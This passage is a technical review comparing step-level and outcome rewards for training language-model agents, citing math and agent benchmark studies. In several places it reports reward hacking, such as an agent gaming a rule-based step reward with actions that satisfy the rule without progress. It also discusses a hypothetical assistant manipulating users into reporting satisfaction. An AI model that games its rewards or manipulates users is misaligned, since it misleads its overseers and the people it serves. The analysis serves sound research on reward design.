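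The theorems don't cover tasks unlike the training data either. The coverage number C compares policies within one environment, and it is infinite for a shop that never appears in the data. The proofs also assume that the set of candidate reward models includes the true one, and the bounds get weaker as that set grows, which is a problem for neural networks. Guo estimates a related measure of complexity at up to about a billion for a model with 8 billion parameters and concedes that the resulting error bounds are vacuous for realistic amounts of data. Experiments are needed to find out whether an agent trained with step rewards does better in a new shop.

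The noise calculations are also incomplete because they treat errors as independent of what the policy does, while training selects for high scores. Suppose an evaluator's errors are normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 0.1, and each behaviour has its own fixed error. On average, the evaluator will overrate the highest-scoring of eight equally good behaviours by 0.14, and the highest-scoring of 1,000 by 0.32. A policy that tries many behaviours over thousands of updates can find even larger errors.

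## Comparisons in mathematical reasoning, where the claim began

The claim that step feedback beats outcome feedback began with two experiments in mathematics whose results differed. In 2022, researchers at DeepMind found that the two kinds of feedback led to correct answers about equally often. In 2023, researchers at OpenAI reported a large advantage for step feedback, but they measured how well an evaluator chose among finished solutions and did not use it to train a policy. Direct comparisons in reinforcement learning mostly came later, and their results are mixed.

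### School word problems

Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, trained a 70-billion-parameter language model on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems with whole-number answers. They measured final-answer error, the share of test problems the model gets wrong, and trace error, the share of correctly answered problems where the solution still contains a wrong step. Human annotators checked 200 problems per model for trace error. In one correctly answered problem, the model worked out that a man uses 6 face masks a day, wrote that "there are 2 days in a day", and multiplied by 2 to get the right answer for two days.

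For outcome feedback, the model attempted each problem 96 times, and the researchers trained it further on the attempts that reached the right answer. For process feedback, they trained the model to imitate worked solutions written by people. Each model then answered the test problems by majority vote among 96 samples. Final-answer error was 23.5% with outcome feedback and 22.3% with process feedback, while trace error was 19.8% and 11.4% respectively. Outcome feedback was therefore nearly as accurate with much less labelling, but it more often led to right answers through faulty reasoning. The size of the gap in trace error is uncertain. Counting only mistakes that both annotators marked, trace error was 7.9% with outcome feedback and 4.8% with process feedback. Counting mistakes that either annotator marked, it was 31.7% and 18.0%.

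Another part of the experiment came closer to testing step rewards than imitating worked solutions did. Uesato and colleagues trained a PRM on human step labels for 1,560 solutions. The policy, which had already learned from the worked solutions, proposed 96 candidates for each next step, the PRM picked one, and the policy then trained on the solutions built this way. Final-answer error was 12.9% and trace error 3.8%. Step labels gave no advantage here, since the errors were 12.7% and 3.4% when an outcome reward model picked complete solutions instead.

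One possible reason is that the outcome reward model had learned to check steps. Its scores agreed with human step labels 85% of the time, but only 77% of the time with the outcome labels it was trained on. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a correct step is easier for a model than working out the answer. They caution that this may be specific to mathematics, where wrong steps rarely lead to right answers.

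They also tested six of their models on pre-algebra problems from MATH, a harder collection. Final-answer error rates ranged from 63.2% to 67.7% and showed no pattern by type of feedback.

### Choosing among finished solutions

*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju et al., 2023) used far more step labels. Human labellers marked about 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions to MATH problems as positive, neutral or negative. A process reward model trained on these labels chose one solution per problem from many samples, as did an outcome reward model. The process reward model's choices were correct on 78.2% of 500 test problems, while the outcome reward model did only slightly better than majority voting. The model that wrote the solutions stayed fixed, with no reinforcement learning.

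The outcome reward model learned from about ten times as many solutions as the PRM, whose training data consisted mostly of convincing solutions with wrong answers. For a fairer comparison, Lightman and colleagues used the large PRM in place of human labellers. They trained small evaluators on identical sets of solutions with three kinds of labels: the large PRM's step labels, its verdicts on whole solutions, and automatic checks of the final answer. Evaluators trained on step labels were best at selecting solutions at every amount of data. The large PRM's whole-solution verdicts also worked better than answer checks, which approve faulty reasoning if the final answer is correct. Some of the step labels' advantage over answer checks therefore came from more accurate labels, and the rest came from showing where the mistake was.

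Lightman and colleagues attribute the disagreement with the 2022 result to scale. In their data, a small amount of step labelling performs about as well as a large amount of outcome labelling, and step labelling outperforms outcome labelling as the number of step labels grows.

They then tested the two large evaluators on Advanced Placement (AP) exams, which American school students take for university credit, and on the AMC mathematics competitions. These exams were released after the model's pre-training data was collected. Each evaluator chose from 100 solutions per question.

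| Exam | Questions | Outcome evaluator | Step evaluator | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP Calculus | 45 | 68.9% | 86.7% | 80.0% |
| AP Chemistry | 60 | 68.9% | 80.0% | 71.7% |
| AP Physics | 45 | 77.8% | 86.7% | 82.2% |
| AMC 10 and 12 | 84 | 49.1% | 53.2% | 32.8% |
| All | 234 | 63.8% | 72.9% | 61.3% |

The overall gap of 9.1 points is about 21 questions. On all three AP exams, the outcome evaluator did worse than a majority vote, so the gap there partly reflects a poor outcome evaluator. On the AMC, where both evaluators did far better than voting, they differed by only three or four questions. The test is some evidence that the step evaluator can handle new questions, but it doesn't show that a policy trained with step rewards would generalise better. OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision*, which announced the work, also says it is unknown how far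 the results extend beyond mathematics.

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling*, found that the step evaluator's advantage in selection does not extend far beyond mathematics. They trained step and outcome evaluators from the same underlying models. In mathematics, with Lightman and colleagues' human labels, the step evaluator chose better than the outcome evaluator. When they trained and tested on 14 subjects, including law and health, the two were about equal. The best evaluator across these subjects was an outcome evaluator that writes a critique before giving its verdict. The step labels outside mathematics came from a language model and were probably noisier, so these results do not isolate the effect of subject.

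Lee and colleagues also blame long solutions. Suppose a step evaluator wrongly rejects 2% of sound steps and one rejection is enough to fail a solution. A sound five-step solution then passes 90% of the time, but a sound 40-step solution passes only 45% of the time. Step evaluators were also particularly bad at judging solutions that contained a wrong step but reached the right answer, which made up 15.3% of a set of human-labelled mathematical solutions. In their training data, every step after the first mistake was labelled wrong. Agents often take many steps and recover from mistakes, so both problems are likely to be worse for them.

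### Training a policy with step rewards

Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026), in *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, trained a 0.5-billion-parameter model on GSM8K, using GRPO and five rewards. Their step evaluator was a rule that marked a step correct if it matched a calculation in the reference solution. The step reward was the fraction of steps that matched, minus a penalty for very long solutions. The outcome reward was 1 for a right answer and 0 otherwise.

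Test accuracy was 63.7% with the step reward alone and 53.8% with the outcome reward alone. Mixtures that weighted the step reward at 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 reached 61.1%, 57.4% and 49.3%. The untrained model scored 33.1%, but it had to answer without writing out any steps, which exaggerates the gains from training. Each result comes from a single run, so it is hard to know whether the 0.1 mixture is worse than the outcome reward alone.

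The ten-point gap is also weaker evidence for step-by-step credit than it seems. The step reward is one fraction for the whole solution, so GRPO gives every step the same advantage, including the wrong ones, and the experiment tests partial credit instead. The rule also uses worked solutions, which the outcome reward does not. The last calculation in those solutions normally gives the final answer, so the "step-only" reward partly includes the outcome.

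The reasoning did not clearly improve either. On a sample of 45 problems, 22% of solutions were logically well formed after step-only training, compared with 40% after outcome-only training and 60% with the 0.9 mixture. These figures contradict the abstract's claim that step-only training improved the validity of steps. Even the share of steps that matched the reference fell, from 79% before any training to 64% after step-only training.

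In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) trained three base models on about 8,000 MATH problems with step rewards only, with outcome rewards only, or with step rewards on every problem and outcome rewards on a tenth of them. The step rewards came from a process reward model (PRM) trained on Lightman and colleagues' labels. The table gives average accuracy on five mathematics tests.

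| Base model | Untrained | Step only | Outcome only | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6% | 45.6% | 43.8% | 47.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5% | 49.3% | 48.3% | 53.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5% | 40.3% | 40.6% | 43.3% |

Step rewards alone did about as well as outcome rewards alone, and the runs with step rewards reached the same accuracy in about 30% of the training steps. Mixed rewards did best. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, they led outcome rewards by five points, but nearly all of that lead comes from AMC23, a test of 40 questions, and the lead on the other four tests averages 0.6 points. For the other two models, the lead is spread more evenly across the tests.

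These results depended on how Cheng and colleagues combined the step scores. When they summed the scores, as is usual, training collapsed by its 25th step. They avoided this by crediting each step with the lowest score from that point on. The table also uses the best checkpoint from each run, so it does not show that the models trained only on step scores eventually learned to exploit the evaluator.

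*Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (Gan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports a less favourable result. They trained the same policy on the same data with plain GRPO and with seven step evaluators. The evaluators' scores counted only when every attempt at a problem failed, since outcome rewards give GRPO nothing to learn from in that case. Plain GRPO raised average accuracy on six tests from 59.2% to 63.0%. Adding an evaluator trained on a fifth of Lightman and colleagues' labels erased that gain, leaving accuracy at 59.0%. Three other evaluators also gave lower accuracy than plain GRPO, and two gave higher accuracy by 0.3 points or less.

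Gan and colleagues' own evaluator averaged 65.4% across the six tests. Its advantage over plain GRPO comes entirely from AIME, a competition exam with 30 questions a year, where it scored 38.9% against 23.3%. On the other five tests, plain GRPO averaged slightly higher, at 70.9% against 70.7%. Step rewards may be most useful on the hardest problems, as one would expect if they are meant to help when every attempt fails, but one small exam is weak evidence for that.

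Poor evaluators could explain such modest results. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (Kim and Yun, 2026) largely removed this possibility by using Lean, a program that checks formal proofs automatically. A Lean proof is a series of commands called tactics, and Lean reports which ones fail. Every tactic in a successful proof received a reward of 1. In a failed proof, tactics before the first error received −0.05 and the rest received −0.1.

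With 64 attempts per theorem, the first model proved 57.9% of a set of competition problems after outcome-only training, 56.8% after step-only training and 59.2% after training on both. On a set of undergraduate theorems, it proved 19.0%, 17.9% and 19.0%. Adding step rewards to outcome rewards raised a second model's scores by 0.4 and 0.9 points on the two sets. Even with exact checks, step rewards helped only a little when added to outcome rewards, and they lowered the first model's scores slightly when used instead.

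Lean checks that a tactic is valid, but not that it brings the proof closer to completion. *Leanabell-Prover-V2* (2025) describes an attempt to reward progress directly by comparing the number of unproved goals before and after each tactic. This did slightly worse than a reward based only on success or failure, as did a reward based on how much each tactic automates. A reward based on the number of tactics did slightly better.

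### From mathematical steps to agent actions

Uesato and colleagues point out that the distinction between process and outcome feedback applies to any sequence of actions. Some lessons from mathematics should therefore carry over to agents. For example, a bad evaluator can undo the gains from a good outcome reward in either setting.

The labels are much harder to carry over to agents. A line of algebra usually either follows from the previous lines or does not. If an agent opens a product page to check whether a sneaker is waterproof, and it isn't, the step may still have been sensible, depending on what the agent already knew and how much effort the check took. Mathematics has a few such cases, and Lightman and colleagues labelled them neutral, for example when a step was valid but made no progress. Early in their data collection, labellers rated several candidates for each next step. The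 solution then continued from a randomly chosen positive candidate, or from a neutral one if none was positive, and it often got stuck in an endless run of neutral steps. An agent that earned full marks for every reasonable action could likewise browse forever. Taking marks away for each unproductive action might make it stop exploring.

Agents' actions also change their surroundings, and an agent cannot always undo the changes. In the formal model that Kim and Yun use, by contrast, a step only adds text to the proof. Agents also gain information by acting, so even a failed search can help by ruling something out.

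Rules for handling mistakes in mathematics do not transfer neatly to agents either. Kim and Yun treat everything after the first error as wrong, and dropping this rule lowered their first model's score on the competition problems from 59.2% to 58.2%. But if the shopping agent opens the leather boots, goes back and buys the right sneakers, the rule would penalise the correct purchase. Gan and colleagues' evaluator suits agents better because it estimates both the chance that a step breaks a sound solution and the chance that it repairs a broken one. If a solution is sound with probability 0.9, and the next step has a 10% chance of breaking a sound solution and a 50% chance of repairing a broken one, the probability that the solution is sound after that step is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.86. Removing the repair term lowered average accuracy after reinforcement learning from 65.4% to 63.2%.

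In one respect, the case for step rewards is stronger for agents than for mathematics. A wrong step in mathematics usually leads to a wrong answer, so rewarding right answers also encourages sound reasoning. Uesato and colleagues expect this to hold less well elsewhere, because bad behaviour can improve the measured result. For instance, an assistant might manipulate its users into reporting that they are satisfied. If users instead judged each action on its own, later changes in their preferences would not affect the reward for the action that caused them, so training would not encourage the manipulation. Uesato and colleagues did not test this argument, and it applies only when step scores don't depend on the outcome. Monte Carlo scores estimate the final reward, so using them would restore the incentive to manipulate.

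## Training comparisons on agent tasks

In mathematics, adding step rewards to outcome rewards usually changed a policy's accuracy by a few points, up or down. Researchers often report much larger gains for agents. One method raised an agent's success rate on household tasks from 66% to 90%. However, another method achieves most of that gain without a step evaluator, by calculating each step's credit from outcomes alone.

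### Step credit without a step evaluator

Feng and colleagues introduced GiGPO (group-in-group policy optimisation) in 2025. Like GRPO, it starts with several attempts at a task, each with one outcome. It finds states that recur across the attempts, such as the same page of search results, and compares what followed the different actions the agent took there. Each action gets the final reward, discounted (typically by 5%) for every further step before that reward arrived. GiGPO normalises these values among the actions taken in the same state and adds the result to GRPO's usual advantage.

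Suppose three attempts at the sneaker task reach the same results page. Attempt A opens the right sneaker, selects the colour and buys it. B opens the leather boots and buys them. C opens the boots, goes back, then follows the same steps as A. Opening the sneaker leads to success two steps later in both A and C, so it gets 0.95² = 0.90 each time. Opening the boots gets 0 in B and 0.95⁴ = 0.81 in C, where success comes four steps later. After normalisation, opening the sneaker has a step advantage of +0.65 both times, while opening the boots has −1.72 in B and +0.42 in C, for an average of −0.65.

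GiGPO treats all visits to a page as the same situation, the kind of equivalence that Jia and colleagues' theorem requires. In practice, the equivalence is only approximate. WebShop's pages don't show which options the agent has selected, so two product pages can have the same text even though pressing buy succeeds on one and fails on the other. GiGPO also can't compare actions if states don't recur, and it can't learn if every attempt fails. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *OpenClaw-RL* that states are hard to group this way when an agent works in a computer terminal.

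GiGPO divides credit more finely than GRPO without using any extra information, so it is the fairer baseline for a step evaluator. An evaluator that beats GRPO but not GiGPO may add nothing beyond that finer division of credit.

### Asking a fixed model about each step

*Credit Assignment Has Been Addressed via Decision Models*, from December 2026, compares its method, DM-PRM, with both baselines. DM-PRM uses Jev 1.13, a commercial model that answers yes/no questions with probabilities. After each attempt, Jev receives the task and a log of the agent's actions and observations, and estimates the probability that each step made progress towards completing the task. Training updates only the agent's policy, not the evaluator.

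The probability p for a step becomes a credit c, which DM-PRM adds to the step's GRPO advantage:

c = (p − μ) / max(σ, 0.1)

advantage = GRPO advantage + w × c

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the probabilities for all steps in all attempts at the task. The floor of 0.1 stops DM-PRM from inflating tiny differences when the probabilities are nearly equal. The weight w is 1 in ALFWorld and 0.3 in WebShop. In the first training iteration in ALFWorld, the average score was 0.15 for all steps, 0.48 for going to a new place, and 0.06 for an action with no effect. If σ is 0.2, the credits for these two kinds of action are +1.65 and −0.45. Because DM-PRM normalises the outcomes and the step scores separately, w keeps its effect even when every attempt fails.

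At the start of training, all eight attempts failed in 9 of the first 16 ALFWorld groups and in 14 of the first 16 WebShop groups. In those nine ALFWorld groups, going somewhere new and opening or handling an object made up 21% of all steps, but 93% of the tenth of steps that received the most credit. Apart from this step credit, the only signal in these groups was a small penalty for invalid actions.

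The policy was Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small open model with 1.5 billion parameters. Each run lasted 150 iterations, with eight attempts at each of 16 tasks per iteration. The table gives success rates on 420 test episodes in seen rooms, 420 in unseen rooms and 500 in WebShop. GraphGPO, another method that uses only outcomes, builds a graph of the states visited and credits steps by how close they come to success.

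| Training method | ALFWorld, seen rooms | ALFWorld, unseen rooms | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 7.6% | 4.8% | 4.4% |
| GRPO | 66.3% | 63.7% | 59.1% |
| GRPO with DM-PRM | 90.0% | 92.9% | 72.2% |
| GiGPO | 86.3% | 86.6% | 66.1% |
| GiGPO with DM-PRM | 91.3% | 93.5% | 69.6% |
| GraphGPO | 88.6% | 88.3% | 73.8% |
| GraphGPO with DM-PRM | 94.0% | 93.6% | 75.9% |

Adding DM-PRM to GRPO raises success by 23.7 points in seen rooms (95% interval 17 to 30), 29.2 in unseen rooms (23 to 35) and 13.1 in WebShop. GiGPO without DM-PRM beats GRPO by 20.0, 22.9 and 7.0 points. Adding DM-PRM to GiGPO raises success by another 5, 7 and 3.5 points, and adding it to GraphGPO raises success by 5, 5 and 2. The evaluator therefore seems to contribute something that outcome rewards don't, but much less than the comparison with GRPO implies. In WebShop, GraphGPO without an evaluator did slightly better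 than GRPO with DM-PRM.

The result most relevant to generalisation is that DM-PRM's lead over GRPO was larger in unseen rooms than in seen ones, so the agent had not merely learned the layouts it trained on. One possible reason is that it learned to search new places, which helps in any room. Agents trained with GRPO and DM-PRM spent 38% of their steps going to new places and 24% returning to old ones, compared with 24% and 48% for GiGPO. The unseen rooms tested the agent on new tasks, but not in a new domain.

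WebShop is a weaker test, because 91% of the test goals in the standard setup also occur in training. On a separate split with only new goals, GRPO reached 69.2% and GRPO with DM-PRM reached 77.0%, in one run each. The 7.8-point lead is evidence that learning carries over to new goals, though many products appear in both the training and test sets.

DM-PRM did not help on every kind of task. On tasks that require the agent to find and move two objects, adding it to GiGPO lowered success in seen rooms from 81.1% to 67.8%. This may be because these tasks often require going back to a place, while the evaluator is prompted to reject returns made "without a reason". The drop may also be noise, since success rates on these tasks varied a lot between runs, and in unseen rooms GRPO with DM-PRM did better than GiGPO on them.

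### Two ways the step credit failed

Another DM-PRM experiment replaced the evaluator with a rule in code. A step scored 0 if it had no effect, was invalid, or repeated an earlier step with the same result. Every other step scored 1. The agent stopped taking actions that had no effect even faster than with the model's scores. But it also began to look around, check its inventory and examine objects more often. These actions produce a response, so they satisfied the rule without advancing the task.

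After 60 iterations, the agent trained with the rule succeeded in 11.4% of episodes in seen rooms and 5.2% in unseen rooms, barely better than the untrained model. By then, plain GRPO had reached 37.1% and 26.4%, and GRPO with DM-PRM had reached 72.1% and 82.9%. Training with the rule still included the outcome reward, but this did not prevent the collapse. The agent's success rate had risen at first, so a very short trial would have made the rule look useful. Each of these figures comes from a single run, though the differences are large.

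The other failure occurred with the model's own scores. In WebShop, the untrained agent mostly bought the wrong product, so the evaluator gave its purchases an average score of 0.08, compared with 0.46 for its searches and 0.20 for all steps. These scores were sensible, but comparing every step with the same average taught the agent to browse more and buy less. In a pilot run, the number of episodes with a purchase fell from 39 to 23 out of 128 within three iterations.

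The solution was to compare each step only with steps of the same kind, such as purchases with other purchases. The original formula discourages a relatively good purchase with a score of 0.15 because it is 0.05 below the average step, but the new formula encourages it because it is 0.07 above the average purchase. A mediocre search with a score of 0.40 goes from 0.20 above the average step to 0.06 below the average search. The credits for each kind of step now add up to zero within a group, so the choice between searching and buying depends on the outcome reward. Even then, a weight of 1 made the agent put off buying, so the main runs used 0.3.

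This problem showed up in the average score for each kind of action, which can be computed from the first batch of attempts alone. A test of the evaluator's accuracy would have missed it, because the individual scores were reasonable. In ALFWorld, the shared baseline did no harm because the actions that complete tasks already scored above the overall average.

It is uncertain how far these results generalise, because they cover one small policy and two simulated environments. Nobody outside the company that makes the evaluator knows what data it trained on. DM-PRM also tells the evaluator how each attempt ended and, in WebShop, instructs it to assume after a successful purchase that the product and options were right. The evaluator is therefore partly distributing a known outcome over the steps, and the method would need changes in settings without an outcome checker. In ALFWorld, the scores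 did more than repeat the outcome, since the kind of step explained 39% of their variance and the outcome 7%. The equivalent figures are missing for WebShop, where the evaluator's question relies more heavily on the outcome.

### Evaluators that learn during training

Some methods update the evaluator along with the agent, so that it can keep up with the changing policy. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards*, do this with a method called iStar. It pairs successful attempts with failed ones and trains a second language model to make the successful ones relatively more likely, using a technique called direct preference optimisation. The reward for an action is then

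β × log(probability under the second model / probability under the agent's previous version)

with β = 0.05. An action that the second model considers twice as likely gets +0.035, and one it considers half as likely gets −0.035. iStar normalises these rewards across the group and adds them to the outcome advantage. The log-ratio is similar to the one Oh and colleagues use for finished models, but iStar recomputes it throughout training. Like GiGPO, it needs only outcome labels.

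Liu and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter agents in WebShop and in VisualSokoban, a puzzle in which the agent pushes boxes onto targets and one wrong push can leave it permanently stuck. They added iStar to RLOO, which is related to GRPO and compares each attempt with the average of the others.

| Training method | WebShop success | VisualSokoban success |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 80.1% | 85.6% |
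| RLOO | 77.4% | 86.3% |
| GiGPO | 84.1% | 85.9% |
| RLOO with iStar | 86.5% | 91.7% |

In VisualSokoban, iStar leads all three baselines by more than five points. In WebShop, it leads GiGPO by 2.4 points, which is less than either method's standard deviation over three runs (2.8 for iStar and 3.9 for GiGPO). These results support finer credit assignment, but GiGPO also provides much of the benefit in WebShop.

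How iStar combines step and outcome rewards made a large difference in single-run WebShop tests. RLOO alone reached 76.6%. Adding the step rewards to the outcome rewards before computing advantages raised this to 81.3%, and normalising the two separately raised it to 89.1%. In VisualSokoban, RLOO alone reached 85.9%, using the environment's own step rewards raised this only to 87.5%, and iStar reached 93.0%. The environment's step rewards are correct by definition, but such rewards can still be a poor guide to which moves lead to a solution.

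Liu and colleagues also tested iStar in SOTOPIA, where two models hold a conversation and a judge model rates from 0 to 10 how well each achieves its private goals. They describe the improvements as up to 14% and 48%, but the 48% is a rise of 0.48 points, from 6.68 to 7.16, or about 7%. The 14% is a rise of 0.14 points, or about 2%.

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *RLAnything*, use a prompted language model as the evaluator and train it too. It judges each step three times, voting +1 or −1, and the step's reward is

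outcome (+1 or −1) + λ × average vote

With λ = 1, a step in a failed attempt gets at most −1 + 1 = 0, and a step in a successful one gets at least 1 − 1 = 0, so bad votes can make the two equal but cannot reverse their order. With λ = 4, they could reverse it, because a step in a failed attempt could get as much as +3 and a step in a successful one as little as −3. The evaluator earns reward when its vote agrees with this combined score, so it learns partly from outcomes and partly from the majority of its own votes. RLAnything also makes tasks easier or harder to suit the agent.

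In ALFWorld, training with a fixed evaluator raised success from 39.0% to 51.1% in seen rooms and from 44.9% to 59.3% in unseen ones. Also training the evaluator raised success to 55.6% and 61.8%, and adjusting the tasks as well raised it to 60.2% and 63.6%. On OSWorld, where an agent operates a computer desktop through screenshots, the full method raised success from 40.4% to 52.1% on the kinds of task it trained on and from 16.1% to 21.3% on other kinds.

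These figures do not show what the step rewards contributed, because every trained agent in that comparison received them. The fixed evaluator agreed with a stronger model's step labels only 47.0% of the time in ALFWorld, so the outcome reward may have produced much of the first improvement. The comparison with outcome-only training consists of learning curves, in which the combined reward did best and the trained evaluator's step rewards alone did better than outcome rewards alone. Step rewards also appeared to help in a test of different weights. After 100 training steps in ALFWorld, success was 48.0% with λ = 1/4, 54.1% with λ = 1 and 53.3% with λ = 4, so a low weight on the step votes was worse than a high one.

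In OpenClaw-RL, Wang and colleagues use the same combined reward and compare it with outcome rewards alone. On the 2024 AIME, an agent that solves mathematics problems with a code tool scored 0.25 with combined rewards and 0.19 with outcome rewards, a difference of about two of the 30 problems. A desktop agent scored 0.33 with combined rewards and 0.31 with outcome rewards, but they tested it on its own training tasks, so that result cannot support a claim about generalisation.

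RLAnything and OpenClaw-RL both compare steps by position, for example the fifth step of one attempt with the fifth steps of the others. This works even where states never recur. But the agent may be searching at step five of one attempt and already buying at step five of another. The comparison could then favour one kind of action over another, as it did in DM-PRM's WebShop pilot.

### Outcome rewards doing as well or better

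The clearest negative result comes from customer-service tasks. *Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning for Tool-Calling Agents with Iterative Reward Calibration* (Modecrua, Kaewtawee and colleagues, 2026) trained agents on the airline tasks of τ-bench and tested them on those of Tau2-Bench. Its step rewards followed rules that seem reasonable. A tool call that exactly matched one in the reference solution earned 1.0, and a partial match earned 0.5 to 0.99. A lookup earned 0.3, and any other change to the database earned 0.1. An error lost 0.1, and a duplicate call lost 0.2.

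Most of the runs used MT-GRPO, a variant of GRPO that normalises rewards separately at each turn. A turn's advantage is the outcome advantage plus the sum of the normalised step rewards from that turn onwards. The table shows the results for a model with 30 billion parameters, of which 3 billion are active at a time.

| Training | Training steps | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0 | 58.0% |
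| GRPO, outcome reward | 480 | 54.0% |
| MT-GRPO, outcome reward | 60 | 68.0% |
| MT-GRPO, intuitive step rewards | 187 | 54.0% |
| Intuitive step rewards, new advantage formula | 251 | 56.5% |
| Calibrated step rewards | not stated | 69.5% |

With the intuitive step rewards, the agent did 14 points worse than with the outcome reward and four points worse than with no training. Modecrua and colleagues explain part of this using the example of lookups, such as retrieving a customer's reservation. A lookup earned a reward of 0.3, but its step advantage averaged only +0.05 because normalisation removes whatever the attempts have in common. Adding the outcome advantage brought the total to −0.65, so the update discouraged lookups even though the rule was meant to encourage them.

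This happens because the outcome term is much larger. In a group of four attempts with two successes, a failure has an outcome advantage of −0.87 (using the n − 1 form of the standard deviation), so a lookup in a failed attempt gets −0.87 + 0.05 = −0.82, slightly better than the −0.87 it would get under plain GRPO. The same lookup in a successful attempt gets +0.87 + 0.05 = +0.92. Lookups were equally common in successful and failed attempts, so the negative and positive advantages should largely cancel, and the harm is probably much smaller than one would infer from −0.65.

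Modecrua and colleagues themselves attribute 70% of the 14-point gap to the learning rate, which controls how far each update changes the model and was three times as high in the outcome-reward run. They attribute another 25% to step rewards spreading the training signal over turns that don't affect success, and only 5% to advantages that point the wrong way. If this is right, the reward design accounts for about four of the 14 points. But the breakdown is an estimate, because none of the runs changes only the learning rate. The size of the gap is also uncertain. The test consisted of 50 tasks with four trials each, so the standard error of the gap is nearly five points even if all 200 trials were independent.

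The two outcome-reward runs also differ by 14 points (54.0% and 68.0%), although neither used a step evaluator. The better run stopped after 60 training steps and the worse one after 480. In a similar run with a 4-billion-parameter model, performance with outcome rewards declined markedly after training step 70. The study therefore shows that plausible step rewards don't guarantee an improvement, but it is weak evidence that they made performance worse.

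To calibrate the rewards, Modecrua and colleagues measured how strongly each type of tool call was associated with success across 5,952 attempts. Lookups were not associated with success, so their reward became 0. Database changes outside the reference solution occurred mostly in failed attempts, so their reward became −0.1. The team also compared tool arguments more strictly, which removed false matches, and used a new formula that reduced the weight of the outcome advantage. With these changes, the pass rate was 69.5%, only three more passes out of 200 than with the outcome reward. The main figure for the 4-billion-parameter model is 66.7%, against 64.6% with outcome rewards, but 66.7% is the top of a reported range that starts at 59.1%.

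Calibration by association can also miss necessary steps. A lookup that every successful agent needs will not be associated with success if failed agents perform it too. Setting its reward to 0 is harmless while the agent already performs the lookup reliably, but it does not encourage an agent that skips the lookup to start performing it.

Modecrua and colleagues cite WebAgent-R1 (Wei and colleagues, 2025) as finding that outcome rewards also work better than dense rewards for web navigation. They give no figures, so the citation alone adds little evidence.

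The last negative result comes from a deliberately simple design. In *Democratizing Tool Learning with Environments Fully Simulated*, Tang, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter agent in an environment where another language model plays the user, the tools and the judge. On a test of multi-turn tool use, the agent scored 32.12 before training, 35.62 after training with one advantage for the whole trajectory, and 33.00 after training with a separate advantage for each turn. On two single-turn tests, the two training methods differed by less than one point, and each scored higher on one test.

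In this experiment, the turn advantages replaced the outcome advantage instead of adding to it, and they involved no comparison between attempts. A turn with a score r of 0 or more got an advantage of (r + 1)/2, so even a neutral turn got +0.5 and training reinforced it. Tang and colleagues themselves call the design naive. The 95% interval for the score of 35.62 is 32.38 to 39.00, which includes 33.00, and each condition had only one run. The experiment is a reason not to replace outcome rewards with crude step scores, but it is not evidence against better ways of combining the two.

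### Confounds in these comparisons

Using the same learning rate for both rewards can distort a comparison. If the outcome advantage and the step credit are independent and each have a standard deviation of 1, their sum has a standard deviation of 1.41, so the step-reward run, which trains on the sum, has a stronger training signal. Common optimisers partly compensate by rescaling their updates, but the stronger signal still reduces the relative weight of the usual penalty for straying from the starting model. Tuning the learning rate separately for each reward would be fairer, but the DM-PRM runs used a single value throughout.

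Run length can favour either side of a comparison. After 60 iterations in ALFWorld, GRPO with DM-PRM led plain GRPO by 35 points and GiGPO by 28 in seen rooms. After 150 iterations, the leads were 24 and 4. Most of the early lead over GiGPO therefore came from learning faster, and a study that stopped at iteration 60 would have greatly overstated the final difference. A longer run also gives an agent more time to find errors in its evaluator, as happened with the rule in ALFWorld. Liu and colleagues report the best checkpoint for iStar, as Cheng and colleagues do in mathematics. This hides any late decline and inflates the scores of methods whose results fluctuate.

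Most of the comparisons use one to three runs per method. In the DM-PRM study, GiGPO's three WebShop runs had a standard deviation of 7.6 points, which is larger than DM-PRM's 6.1-point lead over GiGPO. DM-PRM's lead over GRPO is more reliable because the runs of both methods varied by only about a point, although GRPO had only two runs.

Step evaluators also often have information that the outcome-only baseline lacks. In the DM-PRM experiments, the agent's prompt showed only its two most recent steps, while the evaluator read the log of the whole attempt. The evaluator's question also described a good search strategy, including going to places not yet searched. In WebShop, the log showed when a click had done nothing, which the site doesn't show the agent. Some of the gain may therefore come from advice that a developer could have put in the agent's prompt. Other studies give the evaluator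 a reference solution. In *ToolVerse* (Zhou, Yue and colleagues, 2026), a turn earns 1 if it includes all the tool calls that the reference solution requires at that point and 0 otherwise, so the agent effectively learns from a worked example. In RLAnything's ALFWorld runs, the evaluator was a model twice the size of the agent, and its votes could pass on some of the larger model's knowledge.

Finally, the outcome-only baseline may be weak. The DM-PRM paper reports GRPO results on WebShop from two codebases, which also differ in how they display pages to the agent. GRPO reached 59.1% in the first and 65.8% in the second, where DM-PRM's lead over it fell from 13.1 points to 9.1. GiGPO reached 70.6% in the second codebase, 4.3 points behind DM-PRM. RLAnything and OpenClaw-RL compare their combined rewards only with ordinary outcome training, so their results can't be used to separate the benefit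 of the evaluator's information from the benefit of dividing credit more finely.

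## Tests on tasks and domains outside the training set

Most of the agents in the last section were tested in the kind of environment they had trained in, and even there the evidence on generalisation is mixed. In ALFWorld, DM-PRM's lead over GRPO grew from 23.7 points in seen rooms to 29.2 in unseen ones, according to *Credit Assignment Has Been Addressed via Decision Models*. But when Modecrua and colleagues trained customer-service agents on τ-bench and tested them on its successor, their best step rewards beat outcome rewards by only 1.5 points.

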